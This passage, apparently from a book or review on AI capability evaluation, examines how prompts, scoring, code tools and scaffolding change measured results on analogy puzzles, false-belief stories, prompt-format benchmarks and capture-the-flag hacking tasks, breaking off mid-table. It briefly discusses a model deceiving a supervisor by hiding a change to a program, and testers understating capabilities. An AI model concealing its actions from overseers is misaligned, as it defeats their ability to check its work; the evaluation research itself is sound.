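The version with code had other advantages. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, but let the version with code reason at length first. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0 without code and 1 with it. They also marked the longer answers by hand, and if a response gave no definite answer, they regenerated it until it did. Any of these differences could have affected the score.

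The published version adds two controls. When Webb and colleagues told the GPT-4 that could run code not to do so, it scored 22.5%, close to ordinary GPT-4's 21.7%. When they let ordinary GPT-4 reason in writing before answering, it improved but still did significantly worse than both the people and the GPT-4 that ran code. Written reasoning therefore seems to explain part of the recovery, and running code seems to explain more.

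The two controls are slightly hard to reconcile. The code version usually reasoned at length, which should have helped somewhat even without running code. Perhaps it also wrote less when told not to use code. Hand marking and regenerated answers may have added a few points, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from about 22% to 58%.

Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain the results. The training data for this version of GPT-4 ran to December 2023, after Hodel and West had posted their problems, so it could have included them. But the code version did about equally well on a newly shuffled alphabet.

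GPT-4's score of 21.7% therefore understated its ability to find these rules. It could find many of them, but the test also required a second skill. Letting it use code was a recovery test that supplied this skill but still left the model to work out the analogy. Evaluators of hacking ability similarly give models software tools.

### Whether counting belongs to the ability

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reject the counting explanation. They argue that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet provided. They say they meant to test this understanding, so in their view converting letters into numbers avoids the test. Hofstadter and Mitchell had also excluded arithmetic when they developed the puzzles.

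Their argument is strongest for one-letter steps. When at least one letter of a pair had moved from its usual place, GPT-4 still named the next letter correctly 100% of the time (rounded to the nearest percentage point) and the previous letter 97% of the time. A model that can do this should not need numbered positions to move one letter forward or back.

Webb and colleagues found, however, that GPT-4 correctly identified the interval between two letters only 10.8% of the time, even when the letters were at most two places apart. Naming the letter after v is a different task from saying how far m is from v, and a solver has to recognise the step before repeating it. The teams also used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets. Random guessing among so few intervals would score higher than 10.8%, so the model may have been making a consistent mistake, such as measuring distances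 in the ordinary alphabet, which is not quite the same as being unable to count.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as analogical reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell include coping with an unfamiliar order, whereas Webb and colleagues treat finding a letter's position as a separate skill that supplies the material for an analogy. Webb and colleagues add that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. A claim of inability does not depend on which definition is right, because anyone with access to the code version could have solved many of the puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out written reasoning and worked examples because they were testing a claim about simple prompts.

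Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments is harder for Webb and colleagues to explain. Solvers had to fill in the blank cell in a grid of digits that followed a pattern across the rows and columns. The blank was originally always the last cell. When they put it in a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 71.5% on the original grids and 77.1% on the altered ones. Moving the blank requires no extra counting, and GPT-4 correctly located it in all nine positions of a sample grid.

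Moving the blank could have hurt performance by adding a different side demand. A model trained to continue text can fill a blank at the end by writing what comes next, but for a blank in the middle it also has to use the digits that follow. Lewis and Mitchell asked for only the answer, so an obvious recovery test would be to rerun the altered grids and let the model write out its reasoning.

### Later models

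Neither side tested reasoning models. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, also fell as the alphabet became more scrambled. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small models on the ordinary alphabet and scored each letter separately. On puzzles that move the first letter back one place in the alphabet, a Gemma model given two worked examples got that letter right 23.6% of the time, but copied the unchanged third letter correctly every time. The model therefore had trouble with moving the letter back, although copying a letter is too easy to prove that it understood the rule.

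Later writers sometimes describe the failure more broadly than the evidence allows. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that "language models" do significantly worse on even small variations such as shuffled alphabets, citing Lewis and Mitchell's tests of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell's own paper became more specific, and a 2025 version is titled *Evaluating the robustness of analogical reasoning in GPT models*.

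### Auxiliary demands in smaller models

Counting along the alphabet is an auxiliary demand if the tester wants to measure analogy alone. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish such demands from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but turning the sums into a story adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

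One of their experiments used the digit grids with 13 open models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's accuracy when it had to write the answer, $p_w$, with its accuracy when they checked which of several listed answers it considered most probable, $p_c$. They measured the gap in log odds:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} - \log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}$$

A positive gap means that the model did better when choosing an answer than when writing one. The gap was significantly larger for smaller models (z = 2.631, p = 0.009). Hu and Frank take this as a sign that the demands of writing an answer hide more of a small model's ability.

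Lucky guesses could produce some of this pattern. With eight options, a model that knows nothing might score 12.5% by choosing and 1% by writing, a gap of about 2.6 in log-odds. A strong model that scored 85% and 80% would have a gap of 0.3. The gap would therefore shrink as models improved, even if writing hid no ability.

Two of Hu and Frank's other comparisons avoid this problem. In the grammar test described earlier, a guesser would be right half the time under either method, and asking for an explicit judgment still hurt smaller models more (p = 0.046). Asking also hurt smaller models more when they compared the probability a model gave to the last word of a passage with the probability it gave that word when asked what came next (p = 0.005). But the pattern was not significant for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and on several tests the gap between the two methods hardly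 changed with size among the Pythia models, which had much less training data.

Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On both the digit grids and word prediction, the less demanding method gave better results early on, and the more demanding method caught up later. A developer who monitored training with only the more demanding method could therefore miss an ability until some time after the model acquired it.

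## False-belief stories with a transparent container

In the letter puzzles, GPT-4 got the positions of the letters from code but still had to find the rule itself. Researchers studying false-belief stories also got a failing model to succeed, but they did so by adding a sentence that supplied part of the reasoning being tested.

The ability in question is theory of mind, which means working out what other people know, believe and want. Because deception depends on it, *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a subject for safety testing and includes stories about characters who hide things for personal gain.

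### Kosinski's result and Ullman's alterations

The story of Maxi and his chocolate tests whether someone can follow another person's outdated belief. Psychologists also use the unexpected-contents task, in which a child opens a crayon box and finds sweets. The experimenter then asks what another child, who hasn't looked inside, will think the box contains. The right answer is crayons, and to give it the child has to set aside what they know.

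Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave language models false-belief tasks as text. In one story, a container of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to name what she loves eating, and the correct answer is jam. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote all 40 tasks by hand so that models could not have memorised them.

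Each task had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task, so one that always predicted a false belief would fail. In the version published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, while two GPT-3.5 models solved 20%. GPT-4 solved about 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks.

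In an earlier version of his paper, Kosinski credited GPT-3.5 with the performance of a nine-year-old. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded by altering two of the stories in four ways each. In the first, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Ullman asked about each story in two ways and recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to each possible next word. The table shows the probability it gave to the wrong answer.

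| Ullman's alteration | "believes" or "thinks" (%) | "loves eating" or "will look" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's bag is transparent | 95 | 36 |
| Sam cannot read | 98 | 78 |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | 97 | 81 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 | 63 |
| John's containers are transparent | 94 | 90 |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97 | 74 |
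| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97 | 94 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 | 54 |

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average. Suppose a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody should score it 99%, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers and never learned to multiply. This is a fair point about the machine's method, but a claim that the machine can't multiply would also need evidence that it still fails when it can write out its working. Ullman also allowed that the error about the cat on the box might come from misunderstanding the scene or words like "on" and "in".

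The wording of the question made a large difference. In all eight alterations, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer more probability than the right one after "believes" or "thinks". With the transparent bag, however, it got the other question right, giving popcorn a 58% probability as the food Sam loves eating. Ullman had at first reported a failure there too, but traced it to an extra space in his prompt, which was enough to make chocolate the more probable answer.

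Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found that both people and a sample of 41 open models were more inclined to attribute a false belief when the text described where a character "thinks" an object is than when it described where the character "looks" for it. Some of GPT-3.5's errors may therefore come from the verb. The verb can't explain them all, since GPT-3.5 still gave a 90% probability to the wrong place when asked where John would look among transparent containers.

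### Adding one inference at a time

Shapira and colleagues later applied Ullman's alterations to a larger set of stories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% right when the labelled container was transparent. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. Readers of the altered ice-cream story have to infer that Anna can see through the container, that she looks at it while reading the label, and that she recognises the ice cream. Using a method they called SCALPEL, Pi and colleagues stated these inferences in different versions of the story and measured how much each addition helped.

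The study used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each version of each one, so every score below is based on 280 answers. The model chose between two words, so guessing would score about 50%. It could write at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), too few to reason at any length.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 (% correct) | GPT-4 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22.1 | 20.4 |
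| The container is "see-through" | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| It is transparent and anyone can see inside | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9 | 36.1 |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54.3 | 89.6 |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27.1 |
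| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.7 |

A score of 20% is much worse than guessing, so GPT-4 was not simply confused by the altered story. It consistently preferred the label.

Explaining that people can see into the container made no difference, so a gap in vocabulary is unlikely to be the main cause. It could still have been one of several obstacles, because the explanation would not have been enough if GPT-4 also failed to infer that Anna looks at the container.

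Adding a sentence that says she looks at the container doubled GPT-4's score to 40%, which is still below chance. But this sentence also made the container the last thing mentioned before the question, which might have swayed the model's answer towards it. Pi and colleagues therefore reversed the order, so that she looks first and then reads the label. GPT-4 scored 36% on this version, so most of the gain remained.

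GPT-4's accuracy jumped to 90% when the story said that she recognises what is inside. On a measure similar to Kosinski's, the model solved 11 of the 14 stories, close to its success rate with opaque containers.

Pi and colleagues added two controls after seeing this result. Any extra sentence puts more text between the label and the question, which might itself weaken the label's influence. In one control, the character recognises what the label says, which makes the story about equally long but adds no information about the contents. GPT-4 scored only 27%, so extra length explains little of the jump. However, this control mentions the label again, which may be why the score was lower than the 40% for looking alone.

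The other control tested whether any reference to the character's mind would help. GPT-4 scored 56% when the story said she "visualizes" what is inside, so drawing attention to her thoughts and to the contents seems to have helped, but not enough to explain a score of 90%. The verb weakens this control because people usually visualize things they cannot see. Someone who had just read "jam" might well picture jam, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been sensible.

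OpenAI had by then retired the version of GPT-3.5 in the study, so Pi and colleagues ran the controls only on GPT-4.

### What GPT-4 recovered

The version GPT-4 answered correctly still required it to give the character's knowledge more weight than the label and to connect her delight to what she knew. Pi and colleagues point out that their reworded stories are no more similar to Kosinski's than the ones GPT-4 failed, so familiarity with his stories is a poor explanation for the improvement.

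The story included the fact that a person who looks at ice cream through a clear container knows it is ice cream, so GPT-4 did not have to infer this. Pi and colleagues consider that inference arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. The rise from 20% to 90% therefore came partly from elicitation and partly from help with the test. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than what people do.

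The 90% might also overstate the model's ability, because the right answer in these stories is whatever is really in the container. A model could get full marks by ignoring the character and naming the contents. Kosinski's results count against this explanation, because GPT-4 usually answered with what the label said when the container was opaque. Both studies used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and together they suggest that it could adjust its answer to what a character knew, provided that the story either stated this knowledge or followed a familiar pattern.

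That would be a real limitation for a model trying to deceive someone. To hide a change to a computer program, a model would have to judge, without being told, whether a supervisor who opened the file had noticed the change. But Pi and colleagues changed only the stories. They did not let GPT-4 reason at length or ask it to list what the character could see before answering. Other researchers have improved models' scores with the second method, known as perspective-taking prompting. It would be a better recovery test because the model still has to make the inference itself.

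GPT-3.5's result is stronger evidence of a missing ability. Even when the story said that the character recognised the contents, the model answered correctly little more than half the time. The limit on its answers applied here too, so longer reasoning might have helped.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, reversed a failure by rewording the question without revealing the answer. They used stories in which someone accidentally says something tactless. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The model is asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information, and it scored well below people. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know,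 GPT-4 answered correctly for every story.

The new question contained no extra facts about Lisa, so GPT-4 must have been able to make the inference but avoided committing to it. The expected answer was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model could also have succeeded by giving that answer every time. Strachan and colleagues checked for this with further stories that varied how likely the speaker was to know. The results suggested that LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta that had beaten people on the original test, may have had this bias. The researchers still concluded that excessive caution had caused GPT-4's failure.

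### How people do on the altered stories

Ullman called his alterations trivial because he expected anyone with a theory of mind to handle them. Strachan and colleagues gave versions of them to 757 people, who failed on half. According to Pi and colleagues, the labelled transparent container was among the alterations people found difficult.

Ullman has since qualified his argument. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman write that altered stories add auxiliary demands, and that models can be "wrong for the wrong reasons". A model that doesn't connect transparency with what a character knows may have trouble with physical reasoning, which they would hesitate to call a lack of theory of mind. They still think altered stories are a good way to study how models reach their answers, and they note that models did significantly worse than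 people on these stories.

They also point out that turning a puppet show into text creates the same difficulty as the kiwi problem, because readers expect every detail to matter. In the altered ice-cream story, Anna reads the label and is then delighted, so a reader could reasonably think the label caused her delight.

People make mistakes even on ordinary belief stories. In the data that Trott and colleagues used, people answered 82.7% correctly across stories with true and false beliefs. The best of the 41 open models scored 74.5% and the average was 56.4%, while guessing would give about 50%. A model that scores 80% on such a test does almost as well as the average person.

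### Reasoning models

Newer models do much better on most of Ullman's alterations. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on his eight alterations and reported results for seven. They tested four reasoning models, and also tested one of them, Anthropic's Claude, with reasoning turned off. Each story had two questions. A model earned a full mark if its answer and reasoning were both right, and half a mark if its reasoning came close or it corrected itself when asked to explain.

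| Model | Five stories (out of 10) | Flower in an aquarium (out of 2) | Flower on a suitcase (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 7 | 0 | 0 |

One of the five stories is very close to the transparent bag story. In it, a see-through cardboard box contains toys but is labelled "nike shoes". Claude with reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 all got full marks on it. A developer who had taken GPT-4's 20% as a lasting limit on language models would have been wrong within three years.

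It is less clear how the models improved. De Haan and colleagues changed the characters and objects to guard against memorised answers but kept Ullman's plots, which had been public since 2023. Hu and colleagues warn that developers may train models on published failures, which removes those errors without improving the underlying method. Ullman foresaw this and acknowledged in a footnote that he was probably making future researchers' work harder.

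De Haan and colleagues attribute part of the gain to reasoning, which they think helps models find correct answers they could already reach. Claude's results fit this view, since it earned 10 marks with reasoning and 7 without. But the difference is only three marks on ten questions, and Claude still had the same training when it answered without reasoning.

### The two stories that nearly every model failed

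Both of the remaining stories take place in a room with Adu and Lin. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower to an aquarium. In the other, Adu puts the flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In both stories, Adu then comes back into the room. The questions are where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. De Haan and colleagues expect the model to give the new location, because the flower is in plain view.

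Both stories say that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and neither says that he looks around the room. At the moment he walks in, he presumably still thinks the flower is where he left it, so the models' answer is defensible. Ullman's version with the cat on the box did say that John looks around, but de Haan and colleagues left this out. They also report no human answers to these questions, which might have shown whether the questions are fair. Since there are only two stories and four questions, one ambiguity like this could account for the whole failure.

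De Haan and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene, and a model working from words has to reach it through many steps. *Understanding Large Language Models* similarly notes of the original story that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. Neither work tests this hypothesis, which would also have to explain why the same models passed the see-through shoe box story, which is just as visual. One difference is that the shoe-box story includes the words "you can see what is inside".

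Another possibility is that models have learned to expect a false belief whenever someone leaves a room and an object moves. In its written reasoning about the suitcase, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and never considered what Adu would see on his return. Scores that De Haan and colleagues reproduce from an earlier benchmark of reworded belief stories show how strong this expectation can be. When OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so its average stayed at 64%. The extra reasoning made it more likely to assume that the character was mistaken, whether or not that was true.

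OpenAI's o1 was an exception to this pattern, improving from 37% to 49% on true beliefs as its reasoning effort increased, with little change on false ones. But *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar imbalance when comparing model sizes, as larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Adults also find true-belief stories somewhat harder, though the gap is much smaller. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that limiting how long reasoning models could think improved their performance on theory-of-mind tasks. Getting the best performance from such a model might therefore require giving it less time to reason.

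The models can set this expectation aside when the story gives them a reason. In another of de Haan and colleagues' stories, Lin moves the flower from a chest to a suitcase while Adu is at school, but phones Adu to say he is going to move it. All four reasoning models got full marks. They used what Adu had heard in this story, but did not infer what he would see in the one with the transparent container, which resembles GPT-4's difficulty with the ice cream.

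An obvious recovery test would add to the flower stories what Pi and colleagues added to theirs, first that Adu looks around the room and then that he notices the flower. If the first addition were enough, the original stories had probably just left out a necessary detail. If the models needed the second, they would be failing to infer what a person learns by looking. GPT-3.5 did fail to infer this in the transparent-container stories, where it still gave the wrong answer when Ullman wrote that John looked carefully around the room.

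## Reworded prompts and the scoring of answers

An extra space in one of Ullman's prompts changed GPT-3.5's answer. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such details on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, changing only the formatting of the prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and punctuation. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between two formats of the same task.

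In one task, the model had to say whether the stereotype in a short passage concerned gender, profession, race or religion. Its accuracy was 4.3% when the prompt had a colon after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would score about 25%, so with the colons the model must have consistently favoured wrong labels. A tester who used the colons would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

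Most differences were much smaller. With ten formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst was 7.5 points. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and most were base models, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions.

### How scoring can turn a right answer into a failure

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones, including GPT-4.1-mini, on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual automatic rules and also had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

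Likelihood scoring was the usual rule for multiple-choice questions, and Hu and Frank also used it on the digit grids. The model's choice is the listed answer to which it gives the highest probability of coming next in the text. This can go wrong when the prompt specifies the wording of the reply. In one of the templates, the reply should be "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. Suppose the right answer is B and the scorer compares only the probabilities of the bare letters. A model that follows the instruction might give "I" a probability of 98%, A 1% and B 0.5%. The scorer records A, although the model would have written "I have chosen option B".

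Scores also depend on how the listed answers are worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives each answer the score of its most probable paraphrase, so that a model isn't marked down for assigning a synonym higher probability. On open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, this narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores, usually by raising the lower score and reducing the higher one. Standard likelihood scoring can therefore overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

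Written answers are scored by different rules. For questions about stories, Hua and colleagues used a common rule that measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only half the words match, so the answer scores 0.5 although it is completely right. Under an exact-match rule it would score zero. Mathematics scoring often requires the final answer to appear between set markers, so a model that solves the problem but omits them also fails.

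These errors look like sensitivity to wording because different prompts lead a model to phrase the same answer differently, and the scorer recognises only some of the phrasings. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching for the tasks they took from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, so some of the variation they found may have the same cause.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's scores under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged the written answers, the average was 90.3% and the standard deviation was half a point. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so under the worst template a model that knew most of the answers appeared to know none.

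The scoring method also affected which models ranked highest. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Agreement, automatic rules | Agreement, judging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 4 open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
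| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition problems) | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The scoring rules for MATH did as well as the judging model because they simplify expressions and treat equivalent ones as equal. Scoring can therefore be good without a judging model, as long as the method recognises a right answer in its various forms.

Newer models do not explain this stability, because Hua and colleagues also found it in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-trained relative of the models Sclar and colleagues used. Changing the scoring raised its average from 37% to 56% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 2. But they did not retest LLaMA-2-13B or the punctuation changes, so nobody knows how much of the 76-point gap was due to scoring.

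When Sclar and colleagues checked whether the model's written answer began with the correct one, 24% of single small changes in format moved accuracy by at least five points. When they compared the probabilities of the valid answers instead, only 11% did. Likelihood scoring thus made models look less sensitive to the prompt, whereas in Hua and colleagues' tests it made them look more sensitive. The type of model may explain the difference. A base model often fails to write any valid option, and comparing probabilities avoids this problem. A model trained to follow instructions can usually write a good answer, but that answer doesn't always begin with the text whose probability is scored.

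### A base model and a false-belief test

Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a false-belief test, where a base model may be unable to answer in the required format yet show the competence being tested in the probabilities it gives to different endings. They cite *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, which measured such probabilities in 17 open models, including base models. It did not first record those models failing the test in their written answers, so it supports only the claim about probabilities.

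In one of its stories, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. In the false-belief version, Ed doesn't see this. The text then ends "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the tester compares the probabilities of the two places. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) writes this kind of comparison as

$$\log_2\frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})}$$

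where "start" is the hall and "end" is the study. A positive value is right if Ed missed the move, and a negative one is right if he saw it. Suppose a model gives the hall 4%, the study 1% and the remaining 95% to other words. Left to write freely, it would probably name neither place and fail, but the log ratio is 2, which favours the right one.

The largest base model in the OLMo 2 family, which has 32 billion parameters, produced these results, each based on 48 stories:

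| Ending | Ed missed the move (% correct) | Ed saw the move (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| "Ed goes to get the keys from the" | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| "Ed thinks the keys are in the" | 97.9 | 35.4 |

A model that ignored what Ed saw would choose the hall equally often in both kinds of story. If it chose the hall 70% of the time, it would score 70% on the first kind and 30% on the second. Whatever the rate, the two scores would add up to 100%. The first row of the table adds up to 158% and the second to 133%, so the model did distinguish between the two kinds of story under both wordings. The smallest model in the family, with 1 billion parameters, had totals of only 102% and 104%, so changing the scoring did not reveal an ability in every model.

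The effect of the word "thinks" that Trott and colleagues found also appears in the table, and better scoring does not remove it. Replacing "goes to get" with "thinks" lowered accuracy on the true-belief stories by 40 points. The paper suggests that people mostly write "thinks" when someone may be mistaken, and that models learn this association. It tests the idea on a smaller OLMo model, trained to follow instructions, by calculating how the model's internal activity differs between the two wordings. Adding this difference to the activity for the "goes to get" stories made the model do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, much as the word "thinks" does, so this sensitivity is in the model.

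### Sensitivity that remains

A judging model also makes mistakes. Hua and colleagues had three students mark 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On the story questions, Gemini's agreement with the students' majority verdict was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students agreed with each other only slightly more (0.69), so much of the disagreement may come from the questions. The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts, and *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) offers a way to account for this.

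A model's average score can stay steady even when its answers change with the wording. In the students' marks, Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the GPQA questions. On the other 48%, it was right under some templates and wrong under others, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so the average barely moved. Lucky guesses probably account for many of these changes, because the questions are very hard for such a small model.

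Studies from 2026 differ on how sensitive models are to rewording. In *AlienBench* (2026), models describe a creature from another planet and judges score how novel it is. One model averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings, so the original prompt gave the lowest estimate of what this model could do. Some of the rewordings may have changed the request slightly, though. In one, the creature "evolved" on the planet, which could lead a model to focus on its biology.

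Qin, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give an example closer to a test with right answers. A model correctly picked dogs as the animal that does not lay eggs, but switched to chickens when the word "answer" was in capitals. They also studied 50 open models for changes that don't reach the output. Their measure is based on how much words contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. If $v$ is the log odds that the model gives to the right answer, the joint effect of "green" and "hand" in "He is a green hand" (a beginner) is

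$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green only}) - v(\text{hand only}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

These joint effects often shifted with the format even when the model's answer stayed the same. That is a reason to distrust a model's consistency, but it is weak evidence about the best the model can do.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no such instability in its averages. It gave four models original and reworded versions of 262 dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. No model showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the living thing first. The dilemmas test preferences, however, and two judges had already removed any rewording that might have changed the meaning. Such filtering may be one reason some studies find less sensitivity than others.

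### Why variation is a reason to keep searching

If a model's score varies with the wording, its best prompt must beat its average one. The size of the variation even sets a minimum for the difference. For $n$ prompts with scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, an average of $\bar a$ and a standard deviation of $s$,

$$\max_i a_i - \bar a \;\ge\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

The gap between the best prompt and the average is smallest when one prompt does very badly and all the others are equally good. For Gemma-2 under likelihood scoring, $s$ was 28 points and $n$ was 12, so the best template had to beat the average by at least eight points. Gemma-2's best score was 90%, about the same as its average score from the judging model. Taking the maximum over prompts would have largely corrected for the faulty scoring, because at least one template produced answers in a form the scorer could read.

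A wide spread is therefore a sign that the average understates what the model can do. The easiest check is to read some of the failed answers and rescore them. If the spread remains, the tester should look for better prompts, as Długosz and colleagues did with the mathematics problems. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) takes this approach to sensitivity, measuring how much five chat models could gain on 120 tasks from changes to their prompts.

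The search for the best prompt has to be broad. Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so a tester can't rely on the best prompt from an earlier model. When they changed a format step by step, accuracy kept rising or kept falling about a third of the time, which is what chance would produce, so making small improvements to a decent prompt is not a dependable way to find the best one. Doubling the number of formats from 10 to 20 would widen the gap between best and worst by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* describes a method that tests each prompt on only some of the questions and estimates the rest, which makes it practical to compare more than 100 prompts.

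*Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, reports the average and maximum scores over prompts, as Mizrahi and colleagues recommend, and also a score that combines the two. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of scores.

Reporting only a model's best score across prompts would invite abuse. *ProSA* (2024), another study of prompt sensitivity, acknowledges that people could use its findings to produce cherry-picked evaluation reports. A company advertising a model would pick the prompt with the highest score, but a developer claiming that a model lacks a capability would want a low score and could stop searching for better prompts early. Luck can also inflate the best score. Mizrahi and colleagues used 100 questions per prompt and often about 200 prompts. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly under every prompt, and results were independent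 between prompts, its best score across 200 prompts would be about 64%.

A narrow spread is much weaker evidence that the search is complete. Twelve rewordings of a question may all leave out the same thing, such as room to reason or a tool for arithmetic. The model would then score equally badly on all of them, and the small standard deviation would not show how much it could improve with that help.

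## Hacking exercises with better tools and more attempts

Rewording a prompt doesn't change a model's tools or the number of attempts it gets. Testers of hacking ability have changed these too, and their results bear directly on safety because AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for this ability.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver receives a program, file or small computer system with a planted weakness. Exploiting the weakness reveals a secret text, the flag, which the solver submits as proof. Flags are hard to guess, so luck matters much less than in the multiple-choice tests.

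*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 such exercises taken from a competition for high-school students. The model types a command, sees the result and chooses its next command.

### Four scores on the same benchmark

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, compared their own result at Palisade Research with three earlier ones:

| Year | Team and system | Solved | % |
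|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Benchmark's creators, GPT-4 | 40 of 100 | 40.0 |
| March 2024 | Phuong and colleagues (Google DeepMind), Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 | 29.6 |
| September 2024 | Abramovich and colleagues, EnIGMA agent | 72 of 100 | 72.0 |
| December 2024 | Palisade, mainly GPT-4o | 81 of 85 | 95.3 |

By December 2024, a small team had solved nearly the whole benchmark, although DeepMind's result that March could have led a reader to conclude that language models were poor at hacking.

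The percentages are not strictly comparable because Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 exercises that they considered unsolvable, mostly because those exercises needed internet resources that were no longer available. If all of EnIGMA's successes were among the other 85, it solved 85% of those, so part of the gap between its score and 95% comes from leaving out the 15.

### How much the scaffolding added

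The teams also used different models, so the table alone cannot show whether the models or the scaffolding improved. Turtayev and colleagues ran GPT-4o in several set-ups, which separates the two for that model:

| Set-up | Exercises solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| Basic scaffolding, one attempt | 26 |
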